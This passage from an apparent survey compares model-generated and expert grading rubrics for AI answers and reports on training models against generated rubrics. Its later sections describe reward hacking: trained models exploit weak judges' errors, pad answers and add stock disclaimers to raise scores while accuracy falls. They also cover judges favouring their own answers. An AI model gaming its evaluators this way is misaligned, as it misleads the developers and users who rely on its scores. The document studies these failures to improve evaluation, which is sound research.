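where $Q^+$ applies to edits that improve the answer and $Q^-$ to edits that make it worse. Each is the net number of criteria that changed as a share of those that could have changed.

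Suppose the expert rubric for the acetaminophen question has four criteria, and an answer passes two of them. A model then edits the answer to satisfy the generated rubric, and the edited answer passes three. The transfer, $Q^+$, is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/2, so the edit fixed half of what the answer lacked by the experts' standard. If the edited answer still passed only two, $Q^+$ would be 0, however much its score on the generated rubric rose. $Q^+$ is negative if the edited answer passes fewer expert criteria than the original. For a set of questions, Skalnes and colleagues sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing.

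#### The results on HealthBench

The test used 105 HealthBench questions, 15 from each of its seven themes, and none that HealthBench classes as hard. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the answers and edited them, with instructions to change as little as possible. The three generators wrote their rubrics from the conversation alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded every answer three times on each criterion, and the majority verdict counted. All criteria had equal weight, and a model had reworded the negative ones so that passing was always good.

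| Edit to the answer | Rubric used to measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert | 11% of failed criteria now pass for Claude Opus 5's rubrics; no significant gain for the other two generators |
| Pass every expert criterion | Generated | A significant gain only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics, and not significantly larger than for the others |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert | 55–70% of passed criteria now fail |
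| Fail every expert criterion | Generated | 40–65% of passed criteria now fail |

Answers that satisfied everything in Opus 5's rubrics still failed about nine in ten of the expert criteria they had failed before. With Qwen's rubrics, the answers did not improve at all, although those rubrics had scored only slightly worse than the others on the usual measures.

The second row shows most directly what generated rubrics leave out. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote its answers to include everything the doctors had wanted but hadn't found, yet the generated scores barely rose because the generated rubrics had few criteria for those points.

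Generated and expert rubrics agree much more when an answer gets worse than when it improves. A developer could therefore use a generated rubric to check whether a change to a system has damaged its answers. DeepSeek's rubrics were the best for this. When an answer failed the expert rubric, its score fell about 10 percentage points more on DeepSeek's rubrics than on those from the other two generators. But Opus 5's rubrics were the best target for improving an answer.

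#### Editing one criterion at a time

Skalnes and colleagues also edited the answers one criterion at a time, always starting from the original. For 82–87% of the generated criteria that the original answer failed, editing it to pass the criterion left the results on the expert rubric unchanged. The same was true for 47–57% of the generated criteria that the original answer passed, when it was edited to fail them.

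Individual criteria show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that the answer passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the nearest expert criterion, compared with 3.5 for those it failed. This is probably because a strong answer covers the basic points, which doctors and generators both include, and fails on less obvious ones, where the doctors and the generator chose differently. In the acetaminophen example, both rubrics would include the dose, but perhaps only the doctors' would include the warning about heavy drinking and only the generated one would include how to store the tablets.

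This is a serious limitation for comparing strong models, because their answers differ mostly on the less obvious points. But a generated criterion that doesn't affect scores on the expert rubric may still be a valid point that the doctors left out, and neither transfer nor matching can be used to distinguish it from a useless one.

#### How much of the asymmetry is due to the edits

The edits that made answers worse were much larger than those that improved them. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited answers to fail every generated criterion, it added or deleted an average of 339 words and left the answers 42% as long as the originals. When it edited them to pass every generated criterion, it added or deleted an average of 78 words and made them 46% longer. An answer that has lost more than half its text will fail many expert criteria whatever the generated rubric contains. Randomly deleting words from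 the original answers until they are equally short would show how much of the 55–70% loss comes from shortening alone.

This objection applies less to the edits for single criteria, because the edits that made answers worse left the answers at 92% of their original length. The asymmetry remained, although the worsening edits still changed about twice as many words as the improving ones.

Overlap within the expert rubrics also increases the losses. When an edit made an answer fail an expert criterion it had passed, at least one other criterion in the same rubric also changed in 53% of cases. When an edit made an answer pass a criterion it had failed, this happened in 29% of cases. Removing one piece of advice can therefore make an answer fail several criteria, while adding one usually makes it pass fewer. Overlap also affects recall. If doctors wrote three criteria about calling an ambulance,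 a generated rubric that omits this advice has one gap, but matching counts it as three.

The figures so far come from a single response model. Skalnes and colleagues repeated the test with answers from other models and found the same asymmetry, except with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. A shared developer can't explain both exceptions, because Sonnet 4.6 has the same developer as Claude Opus 5, one of the three generators, but Grok 4.20 doesn't share a developer with any of them.

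## Whether a model omits the failures it is itself prone to

Generated rubrics leave out many of the criteria experts ask for, but these omissions may be unrelated to the generator's own weaknesses. If a model does tend to leave out the failures it is prone to, then grading with its own rubric will make it overrate its answers most where it performs worst, and a benchmark built on its rubrics will favor it over competing models.

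The claim is that a generator's rubric covers a smaller share of the expert criteria that the generator's own answers fail than of those they pass, and that the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the difference.

### What a test would have to show

In an invented example, model A answers a set of questions for which experts have written 40 criteria. Its answers pass 25 of them and fail 15. Model A also writes rubrics for the same questions, and these cover 15 of the 25 passed criteria (60%) and 5 of the 15 failed ones (33%), a gap of 27 percentage points.

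This gap could exist without any blind spot particular to A, because some criteria require obscure knowledge, such as what to do when the umbilical cord comes out first. Most models would fail such a criterion when they answer, and most would leave it out of a rubric.

Comparing A with a second generator separates the two explanations. Suppose model B also writes rubrics, and its coverage is counted on the same two groups, still sorted by A's answers. If B covers 14 of the 25 (56%) and 5 of the 15 (33%), its gap is 23 points, so difficulty accounts for nearly all of A's gap. If B covers 14 of the 25 and 8 of the 15 (53%), its gap is 3 points, and about 24 points of A's gap are due to A itself.

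Model B has weaknesses too, so a complete test also has B answer the questions. These invented numbers continue the case in which B covers 8 of the 15:

| Expert criteria | Number | Covered by A's rubrics | Covered by B's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' answers pass | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Only A's answers fail | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Only B's answers fail | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Both models' answers fail | 5 | 2 | 2 |

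The middle two rows matter most. Let $c_A(B)$ be the share that A's rubrics cover of the criteria that only B's answers fail, and define the other three shares in the same way. The effect is then

$$D=\frac{[c_A(B)-c_A(A)]+[c_B(A)-c_B(B)]}{2}=\frac{(0.6-0.3)+(0.6-0.4)}{2}=0.25$$

If the criteria that only A fails are harder to think of, both generators cover fewer of them, and the effect cancels out. The effect of one generator writing longer rubrics also cancels out.

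The standard error of $D$ is about 0.15 with 10 criteria in each row, so a value of 0.25 could easily be due to chance. It would be about 0.05 with 100 criteria in each row. The test would also need several answers per question, because a single answer can fail a criterion by chance. The judge should come from a third model family, since some judges favor their own answers.

### How a model could come to omit its own failures

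The simplest explanation for such omissions is missing knowledge. A model that doesn't know the daily maximum for acetaminophen can't state it in an answer or require it in a rubric. Better prompting wouldn't help in that case, but a reference answer or document containing the figure would.

Repairing a rubric from observed failures may not help either. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) includes a prompt for adding criteria when a rubric doesn't distinguish between two answers. The prompt instructs the model to count only failures it can confirm from the instruction and the answer, and to drop any that need outside knowledge, such as a wrong date or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. This rule keeps the model's false beliefs out of the rubric, but it also prevents this step from filling gaps in the model's knowledge.

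A model might also base its criteria on the answer it would give. If a question about savings leaves out the interest rate and the model would assume 3%, it may write criteria that check the calculation but not whether the response points out the missing rate. This can happen even if the model would agree, when asked, that the missing rate matters, so the omission doesn't depend on a lack of knowledge.

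*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) contains a possible example. One of the methods it uses for comparison trains Qwen 3.5 9B with criteria that the model's starting version writes and applies. One task asks whether a video clip contains a humorous punchline. The correct answer is no, but three criteria written before training assume the clip is funny. Two later criteria reward the correct answer, but the generator then copies both word for word with the opposite sign, which cancels them out. If Qwen would also have called the clip funny when it answered, this fits the explanation that a model omits the failures it is prone to.

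The third possibility is that it's hard to list in advance what an answer should not contain. A task usually implies a limited number of requirements, but an answer can go wrong in endless ways. In an example from *RubricArmor*, an answer to "What is the capital of France?" names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name. Hardly anyone would think of a criterion about the continent before seeing that answer.

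People who write criteria in advance also have this problem. It leads to missing criteria for all kinds of errors, no matter who makes the errors, so it wouldn't by itself produce a difference between A and B in the test.

Combining criteria about required content with criteria about content to avoid could hide a gap, though. An answer passes a criterion about content to avoid unless it makes that mistake, so answers pass most of these criteria. Suppose 10 of the 25 criteria that A passes are of this kind and A's rubrics cover only 2 of them. Then A's rubrics cover 13 of the other 15 passed criteria (87%). If all 15 failed criteria concern required content, the gap in coverage between passed and failed criteria is 53 points for required content, compared with 27 points for all criteria. A test should therefore analyze the two kinds of criteria separately.

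### The closest existing study

No published study seems to have tested this claim by having several models write rubrics for their own and one another's answers. Skalnes and colleagues came closest, using rubrics from three models and answers from nine, but only DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplied both. They were studying whether edits that satisfy one rubric raise the score on another. They plot the results for each response model but don't test whether DeepSeek's rubrics are worse at finding the faults in DeepSeek's answers.

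Their results do show how large the effect of difficulty can be. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the answers in the main experiment, and none of the three generators is related to it. The table shows the percentage of generated criteria with a similarity of at least 5, on a scale from 0 to 9, to the nearest expert criterion:

| Generator | Criteria that Terra's answers pass | Criteria that Terra's answers fail |
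|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41 | 30 |

The gaps are 11 to 19 points, although no generator was grading its own answers. These figures start from the generated criteria, while the claim is about the share of *expert* criteria that a generated rubric covers. But editing the answers one expert criterion at a time gave a similar result. For all three generators, making an answer fail an expert criterion it had passed was more likely to change a verdict on the generated rubric than making it pass one it had failed. Part of that difference may arise because the edits that made answers worse changed more words.

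Poor coverage of a model's own failures in its rubrics doesn't tell a developer much on its own, since much of the gap in the invented example could arise between unrelated models.

Much of the material for a proper test already exists. The eight other response models met 45% to 67% of the expert criteria on the 105 HealthBench questions, so there are many failures to study. HealthBench averages about ten criteria per question, which gives about 1,000 in total. If Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B also answered the questions, all three rubric generators would also be response models. If each pair of models had about 100 criteria that only one of them failed, an effect as large as the one in the example would be easy to detect. The real error would be somewhat larger, though, because criteria for the same question aren't independent.

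### Rubrics that reward an overconfident answer

The first indirect evidence comes from two RubricBench cases: the request for Java code that converts "all the cases" of SQL queries, and the savings question that gives no interest rate. In both, the generated rubric rewards the answer that claims too much, as we would expect if the generator had based the criteria on the answer it would have given.

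The human annotators also wrote their criteria from the instruction alone and avoided this mistake, so the generator didn't need to see the answers to avoid it.

The omissions are also unlikely to come from one bad draft. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sampling up to 32 rubrics per task didn't make judges more accurate, so generated rubrics seem to miss much the same things every time.

The cases still don't establish that a model omits the failures it is itself prone to, because the generator might have answered these questions well. A model that would ask for the interest rate in a conversation could still write criteria about arithmetic, since a request for checkable criteria may lead it to look for something to calculate. Researchers would need to give the generator the same questions and see whether it asks for the missing information or guesses.

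*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests the same weakness on a larger scale. It has 169 tasks in six categories that can't be completed as stated, and 48 that can. Each impossible task comes with evidence and a certificate that lists which claims an answer may and may not make. A model writes a rubric, and the benchmark checks whether the rubric rewards an answer designed to exploit it over an honest one.

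On 45 tasks selected as a stress test, the best generator's rubrics were exploitable 36% of the time. Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploitable. A generic stand-in that favors decisive answers was exploitable 64% of the time, and seven generators did worse.

These rates depend heavily on how the benchmark verifies an exploit. For one generator, the rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7% under three setups of the model that checks against the certificate, with the same rubrics, answers and judge's scores. The benchmark therefore shows that generated rubrics often reward claims that nobody could support, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. As with RubricBench, linking these results directly to the generator's own failures would require its own answers to the impossible tasks.

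### Whether the gaps differ between models

If each model has its own blind spots, different generators should leave out different criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduces GER-Eval to study how models write and apply their own criteria. The study used five models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) on chatbot answers, dialogues, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. Each model wrote five to eight criteria, such as coherence or accuracy, for a whole dataset, with a rating scale for each.

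They conclude that models apply their own criteria consistently but that these criteria transfer poorly to other models, and they describe each model as having its own "evaluation dialect". Chen and colleagues go further and call it methodologically flawed to write a rubric with one model and use it for all models.

The results support this only in part. Siro and colleagues had each model score the same texts with and without examples in the prompt and counted how often the scores agreed. For GPT-4o's own criteria, agreement ranged from 59% on news summaries to 92% on biomedical ones. But scores based on human criteria were more stable in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while scores based on the model's own criteria were more stable in 5. Models therefore don't seem to apply their own criteria more consistently than human criteria.

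For the transfer test, several models scored the same texts with criteria from GPT-4o or Llama. The test measured their agreement by intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than chance. For dialogues, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 with Llama's criteria and from 0.40 to 0.78 with GPT-4o's. For the biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 for every criterion from either model.

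This test measures whether judges agree when they apply the same criterion, not whether generators write the same criteria. On the biomedical summaries, the correlation for "clarity" was only 0.04, even though almost any model would include clarity in a rubric. The models also did badly on these summaries when they used human criteria, with rank correlations between their scores and people's of −0.09 to 0.30. The disagreement probably came mostly from how the models applied the criteria.

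The lists of criteria are more direct evidence. For dialogues, GPT-4o and Llama both included relevance, engagement and coherence. GPT-4o added depth, creativity, politeness and humor, while Llama added fluency and contextual understanding. So two models can leave out different things, but these qualities are much broader than the specific criteria that decide whether a medical answer is safe. Siro and colleagues also didn't check whether a model did badly on the qualities it left out.

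Siro and colleagues' results fit the missing-knowledge explanation somewhat better. On the biomedical summaries, as few as 33% of a model's criteria matched a human one, compared with at least 67% for chatbot answers. They attribute this to the specialized knowledge that the biomedical task requires.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Other research suggests that most models share many gaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined benchmark results for hundreds of models and found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. One pair with no publicly known connection, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of such questions. More accurate models had more errors in common, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

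*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in a multiple-choice test. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison includes older models, and a correlation in probability forecasts may not carry over to rubric writing.

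None of these studies involved rubrics, and answering a question isn't the same as listing what a good answer needs. If the pattern does carry over, it creates a problem for the test with models A and B, because a criterion that both models fail and both omit would look difficult even if experts find it obvious. A $D$ near zero would then mean only that the two models have no *separate* blind spots, and they could still share many.

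A blind spot that models share has different consequences from one that only the rubric's writer has. If GPT and Claude both fail to ask for a missing interest rate, and neither writes a rubric that checks for this, both get inflated scores but their ranking may be right. If only GPT has the weakness and GPT writes the rubric, the ranking is wrong as well.

Pooling criteria from several models could still help, because a pooled rubric can keep a criterion that only one model proposed, whereas a majority vote would discard it. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of questions. That figure overstates what the models know, since some models will have guessed correctly. Someone would also have to decide which of the unusual criteria are correct.

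*RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety rubrics for AI agents, compared rubrics by GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B on 200 training examples. The three models' rubrics gave broadly similar scores, while a version revised by people was generally stricter. *RUBAS* suggests that the revision mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or vague. If so, the models were lenient in much the same way. That is consistent with shared gaps, but the comparison doesn't show whether their rubrics left out the same criteria.

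### Models that overlook their own mistakes

The clearest evidence that models overlook their own mistakes comes from studies of models as judges. Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are objective, so vague wording can't fully explain the preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, removing the rubric did not weaken this preference, and showing judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%.

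A model that doesn't recognize a mistake in an answer probably won't write a criterion against that mistake in advance. But a judge may be convinced by an answer whose reasoning resembles its own, while a model writing a rubric has no answer in front of it. The same model could write "handles an empty list" as a criterion and later miss that its own code doesn't.

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) provides evidence against a strong effect. In this study, an agent divides a task into subtasks, and a rubric for each subtask is used to grade the work. The researchers varied who wrote the criteria and who applied them:

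| Who wrote the criteria | Who applied them | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model | The agent's own model | 72.26 |
| Kimi, a larger outside model | The agent's own model | 71.41 |
| Kimi | Kimi | 73.10 |

When the same model applied the criteria, Kimi's rubrics did no better than the agent's own. They should have done better if the agent's rubrics had left out its typical failures and Kimi's hadn't. Using Kimi to both write and apply the criteria gave a 0.84-point advantage, which the researchers describe as within the variation between repeated runs.

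That comparison is as close as any of these studies gets to model B, but it measures task success, not coverage of criteria. In the first two rows, the judge was still the agent's own model, which could have overlooked the same failures even when Kimi had written a criterion against them. Kimi may also have the same blind spots. An agent's subtasks often state what has to be done, so they leave fewer unstated requirements to miss than a medical question does.

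### How pruning could remove the missing criteria

Even if a generator writes a criterion against one of its own failures, a later step may delete it. Rubricon removes criteria that the weaker model's answers pass more often than the stronger model's do. In the experiments by Tkachenko and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was both the generator and the stronger model, so this filter can remove a criterion that exposes a weakness of GPT-5.1.

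Suppose the criterion for the savings question is "asks for the missing interest rate". GPT-5.1 usually assumes a rate and calculates, so only two of its five answers pass. Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker model, asks more often, and two of its three answers pass. The strong-weak edge is

$$e=\frac{2}{5}-\frac{2}{3}=-0.27$$

This is below the threshold of −0.10, so Rubricon deletes the criterion. If the true pass rates are 40% for GPT-5.1 and 67% for Llama, Rubricon will delete the criterion in about two-thirds of cases, given the small number of answers.

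This is an inference from how the procedure works, and no one has reported an actual case. Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model's answer can be better but say that choosing suitable models makes this unlikely. That is reasonable for whole answers, but a model that is better overall can be worse on one criterion. A weak model might, for example, ask for clarification more often because it is less able to guess what the user meant.

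The risk is limited to criteria on which the weaker model does better. If neither model's responses include a request for the rate, the edge is 0 and the criterion stays. Pruning also slightly raised Rubricon's average agreement with expert rubrics in the first round, although that average could rise even if pruning removed a few important criteria.

In a second round, Rubricon's probing steps might find the same weakness again, but pruning reuses the same eight sample answers, so the criterion would get nearly the same edge and probably be deleted again. RRD has a similar filter, and when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, its answers were also the stronger ones.

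Using a stronger model from another developer would reduce the problem. If Claude's answers usually ask for the interest rate, the criterion gets a positive edge regardless of what GPT-5.1 does. A developer could also have a person read the criteria with the most negative edges before deleting them.

### Whether probing and separate reviewers recover omissions

Some omitted failures can clearly be recovered without new information. In Rubricon, a separate reviewer lists the faults of a deliberately bad answer. This step, called negative probing, improved agreement with expert rubrics more than any other. Tkachenko and colleagues write that existing models can't properly judge the rubrics they generate, so they gave each model call a narrower task.

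*RubricArmor* uses the same idea in a loop of up to seven rounds. An attacker writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious defect. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge checks whether the defect is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric until the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the valid criteria. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fills all of these roles, and GPT-4.1 mini applies the criteria.

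The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. They also tried two reduced versions of the loop:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rubric from the task alone | 70.11 |
| The attacker only describes possible defects | 71.69 |
| The attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.80 |
| Full loop | 77.09 |

Asking the model what its rubric might miss added little, and on one set of chat questions it lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. The full loop added 7 points. Neither reduced version includes the quality judge, so the difference may come partly from checking the defects and partly from writing a flawed answer. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, so most repairs seem to have changed existing criteria.

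Since one model did all of this, it must have been able to recognize defects that its first rubric didn't cover. This fits the idea that listing errors in advance is hard, and it makes it unlikely that missing knowledge caused the omissions that the loop repaired.

But the gains may not all come from finding omissions. They were largest on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and math questions, at 12 to 13 points each, and smallest on safety, at less than 2. *RubricArmor* requires each criterion to contain the facts needed to apply it, so on a math problem the rubric can include the solution. The seven rounds of attack and repair also give the model more chances to solve the problem. The loop added less than a point on JudgeBench for GLM-5.1, which was already right 85.4% of the time.

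Neither Rubricon nor *RubricArmor* measures whether the generator's own answers fail the recovered criteria. There is reason to expect the hardest such criteria to stay missing, because the attacker has to produce a defect on purpose and the quality judge has to recognize it as one. A model that always assumes an interest rate without noticing that this is a mistake is unlikely to do either. *RubricArmor* notes that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

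Researchers could test this by keeping the same generator but taking the attacker and the quality judge from another developer, then comparing the criteria that each version of the loop adds. If the outside models mostly found failures that appear in the generator's own answers, and the single-model loop did not, that would be much stronger evidence for the claim than anything available now.

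## What happens when models are trained on generated rubrics

A rubric that omits a lot can still rank finished answers sensibly. The omissions matter more in training, because training keeps changing the response model's answers to raise the score. In 2026, several groups found that the score can rise while the answers get worse.

### From a score to a reward

Most of these studies use GRPO, the method that Dhole and others used to train rubric generators. Here the model in training writes answers instead of rubrics, usually 8 or 16 to each question. The judge grades them all with the same rubric, and each score $R_i$ becomes an advantage:

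$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The table shows four answers to the acetaminophen question, graded on the dose (weight 5), the daily maximum (3) and when to see a doctor (1). In the last two columns, the judge wrongly finds the daily maximum in the answer that gives only the dose.

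| Answer covers | Score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Dose and doctor | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Dose only | 0.56 | −0.09 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Doctor only | 0.11 | −1.49 | 0.11 | −1.62 |

One wrong verdict makes training encourage an answer it should discourage and fail to encourage a better one. Only score differences within the group of answers affect the update, so a criterion that every answer passes has no effect. A fault that no criterion covers has no effect either, even if only one answer has it.

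### First results

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The researchers computed the reward in two ways. The first was the usual weighted sum, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. In the second, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

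The single rating worked better overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA gain is smaller but more reassuring, because GPQA has an answer key. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

The researchers also trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which doctors' rubrics exist, and tested on 1,000 others:

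| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8 |
| Generated rubrics, from reference answers | 35.9 |

Generated rubrics did as well as the doctors' when the generator had a reference answer (the gap of 1.1 points is probably noise). This is surprising because generated rubrics miss many expert criteria. Perhaps training on almost any detailed rubric makes a small model cover more points, which the doctors' rubrics reward. Rubricon's advantage over RRD on doctors' criteria suggests that rubric quality still makes some difference. HealthBench scores are based on the criteria an answer meets, so they can't show whether training made the model worse in ways that no criterion covers.

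*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) uses checklists differently. (A reward model learns to predict people's preferences as a score.) According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the method writes a checklist for each instruction, adds up the weighted verdicts and trains with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of answers, so the checklist score only has to rank the better answer above the worse one.

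### Reward hacking through the judge

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for two possible sources of it, errors by the judge and faults in the rubric. They checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of a stronger panel using the same rubric, and checked the rubric by comparing strong judges that had it with strong judges that didn't.

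One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers during training, and an answer met a criterion only if all three agreed. The panel's grades did not affect the reward.

One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% of both. Most of the weak judge's errors were passing responses on criteria they didn't meet. Weak judges remain common because training needs a great many verdicts and weak judges are much cheaper.

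#### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had just learned to satisfy, meaning those that the training judge passed now but had failed at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}$$

If the judge newly passes ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A criterion that only two members reject doesn't count as rejected, which keeps the rate conservative.

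| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. The same happened on HealthBench, where the score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also climbed by about 25 points.

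The rate somewhat exaggerates the growth in exploitation. Judges grade borderline criteria inconsistently, so some wrong passes appear and disappear at every check. As real improvement slows, these make up a larger share of new passes, even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. The fall in HealthBench scores is better evidence that something went wrong.

The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails. The strong judge scored 80, the same as the panel, and GPT-4o mini scored 75–76. When the panel rejects something that gpt-oss-120b passed, the panel may be wrong, so some of the 15–28% is probably not exploitation.

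#### Three kinds of judge error

GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each of 53,447 undeserved passes, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the judge passes an answer that has only some of them. One criterion in the data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. An answer could pass with only half of that.
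- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** An answer to the acetaminophen question says not to exceed the recommended amount, and the judge passes it for giving the daily maximum.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says how many hours to leave between doses. That is a related point, and the judge accepts it as the daily maximum.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind. RubricHub's instructions already required one check per criterion, but its generators didn't always follow them.

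#### Knowing when to stop

Running three judges throughout training is too expensive for most developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The model in training answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the check compares the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric.

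The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops shrinking. But this check measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it doesn't help if the rubric is flawed.

### Reward hacking through the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the medical model trained with the strong judge, which had shown little sign of exploiting errors. The three panel models compared its answers with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

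The judges without a rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Overall quality fell with both judges, but the drop with the weak judge was about twice as large in medicine and five times as large in science as the drop with the better judge.

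The instructions to the rubric-free judges affect how strong the 78.4% is as evidence. The judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that standard, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers.

A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), repeated the comparison with other models and without showing the judges a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers 65.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 93.6% of the time. The science result can't be interpreted because the judges disagreed so widely: DeepSeek preferred the untrained model 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 90.3%. Both judges preferred the trained model on writing and, less clearly, on dialogue. The reversal is therefore well supported in medicine but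 doesn't happen in every field.

#### What the rubrics reward

To explain the decline, Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 rubrics. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. In the doctors' rubrics in HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Both sets probably give more weight to the first kind because possible errors are hard to list in advance.

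Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate for safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, because a model can add the same sentence about seeing a doctor to every answer.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given question, the more presence criteria an answer met, the longer it was (a correlation of 0.53) and the more incorrect claims it made (0.20). But the share of an answer's claims that were wrong was unrelated to how many presence criteria it met (−0.01). So the model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

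This evidence is all correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a model on the same rubrics with more negative criteria, and they ran each configuration only once. On HealthBench questions, judges with the doctors' rubric preferred the trained model while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one in 33.0% of cases. With the generated rubrics, this happened in 70.4% of cases (both figures exclude ties). The difference fits the idea that more negative criteria help, but the questions differed too.

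#### Why omissions matter more in training

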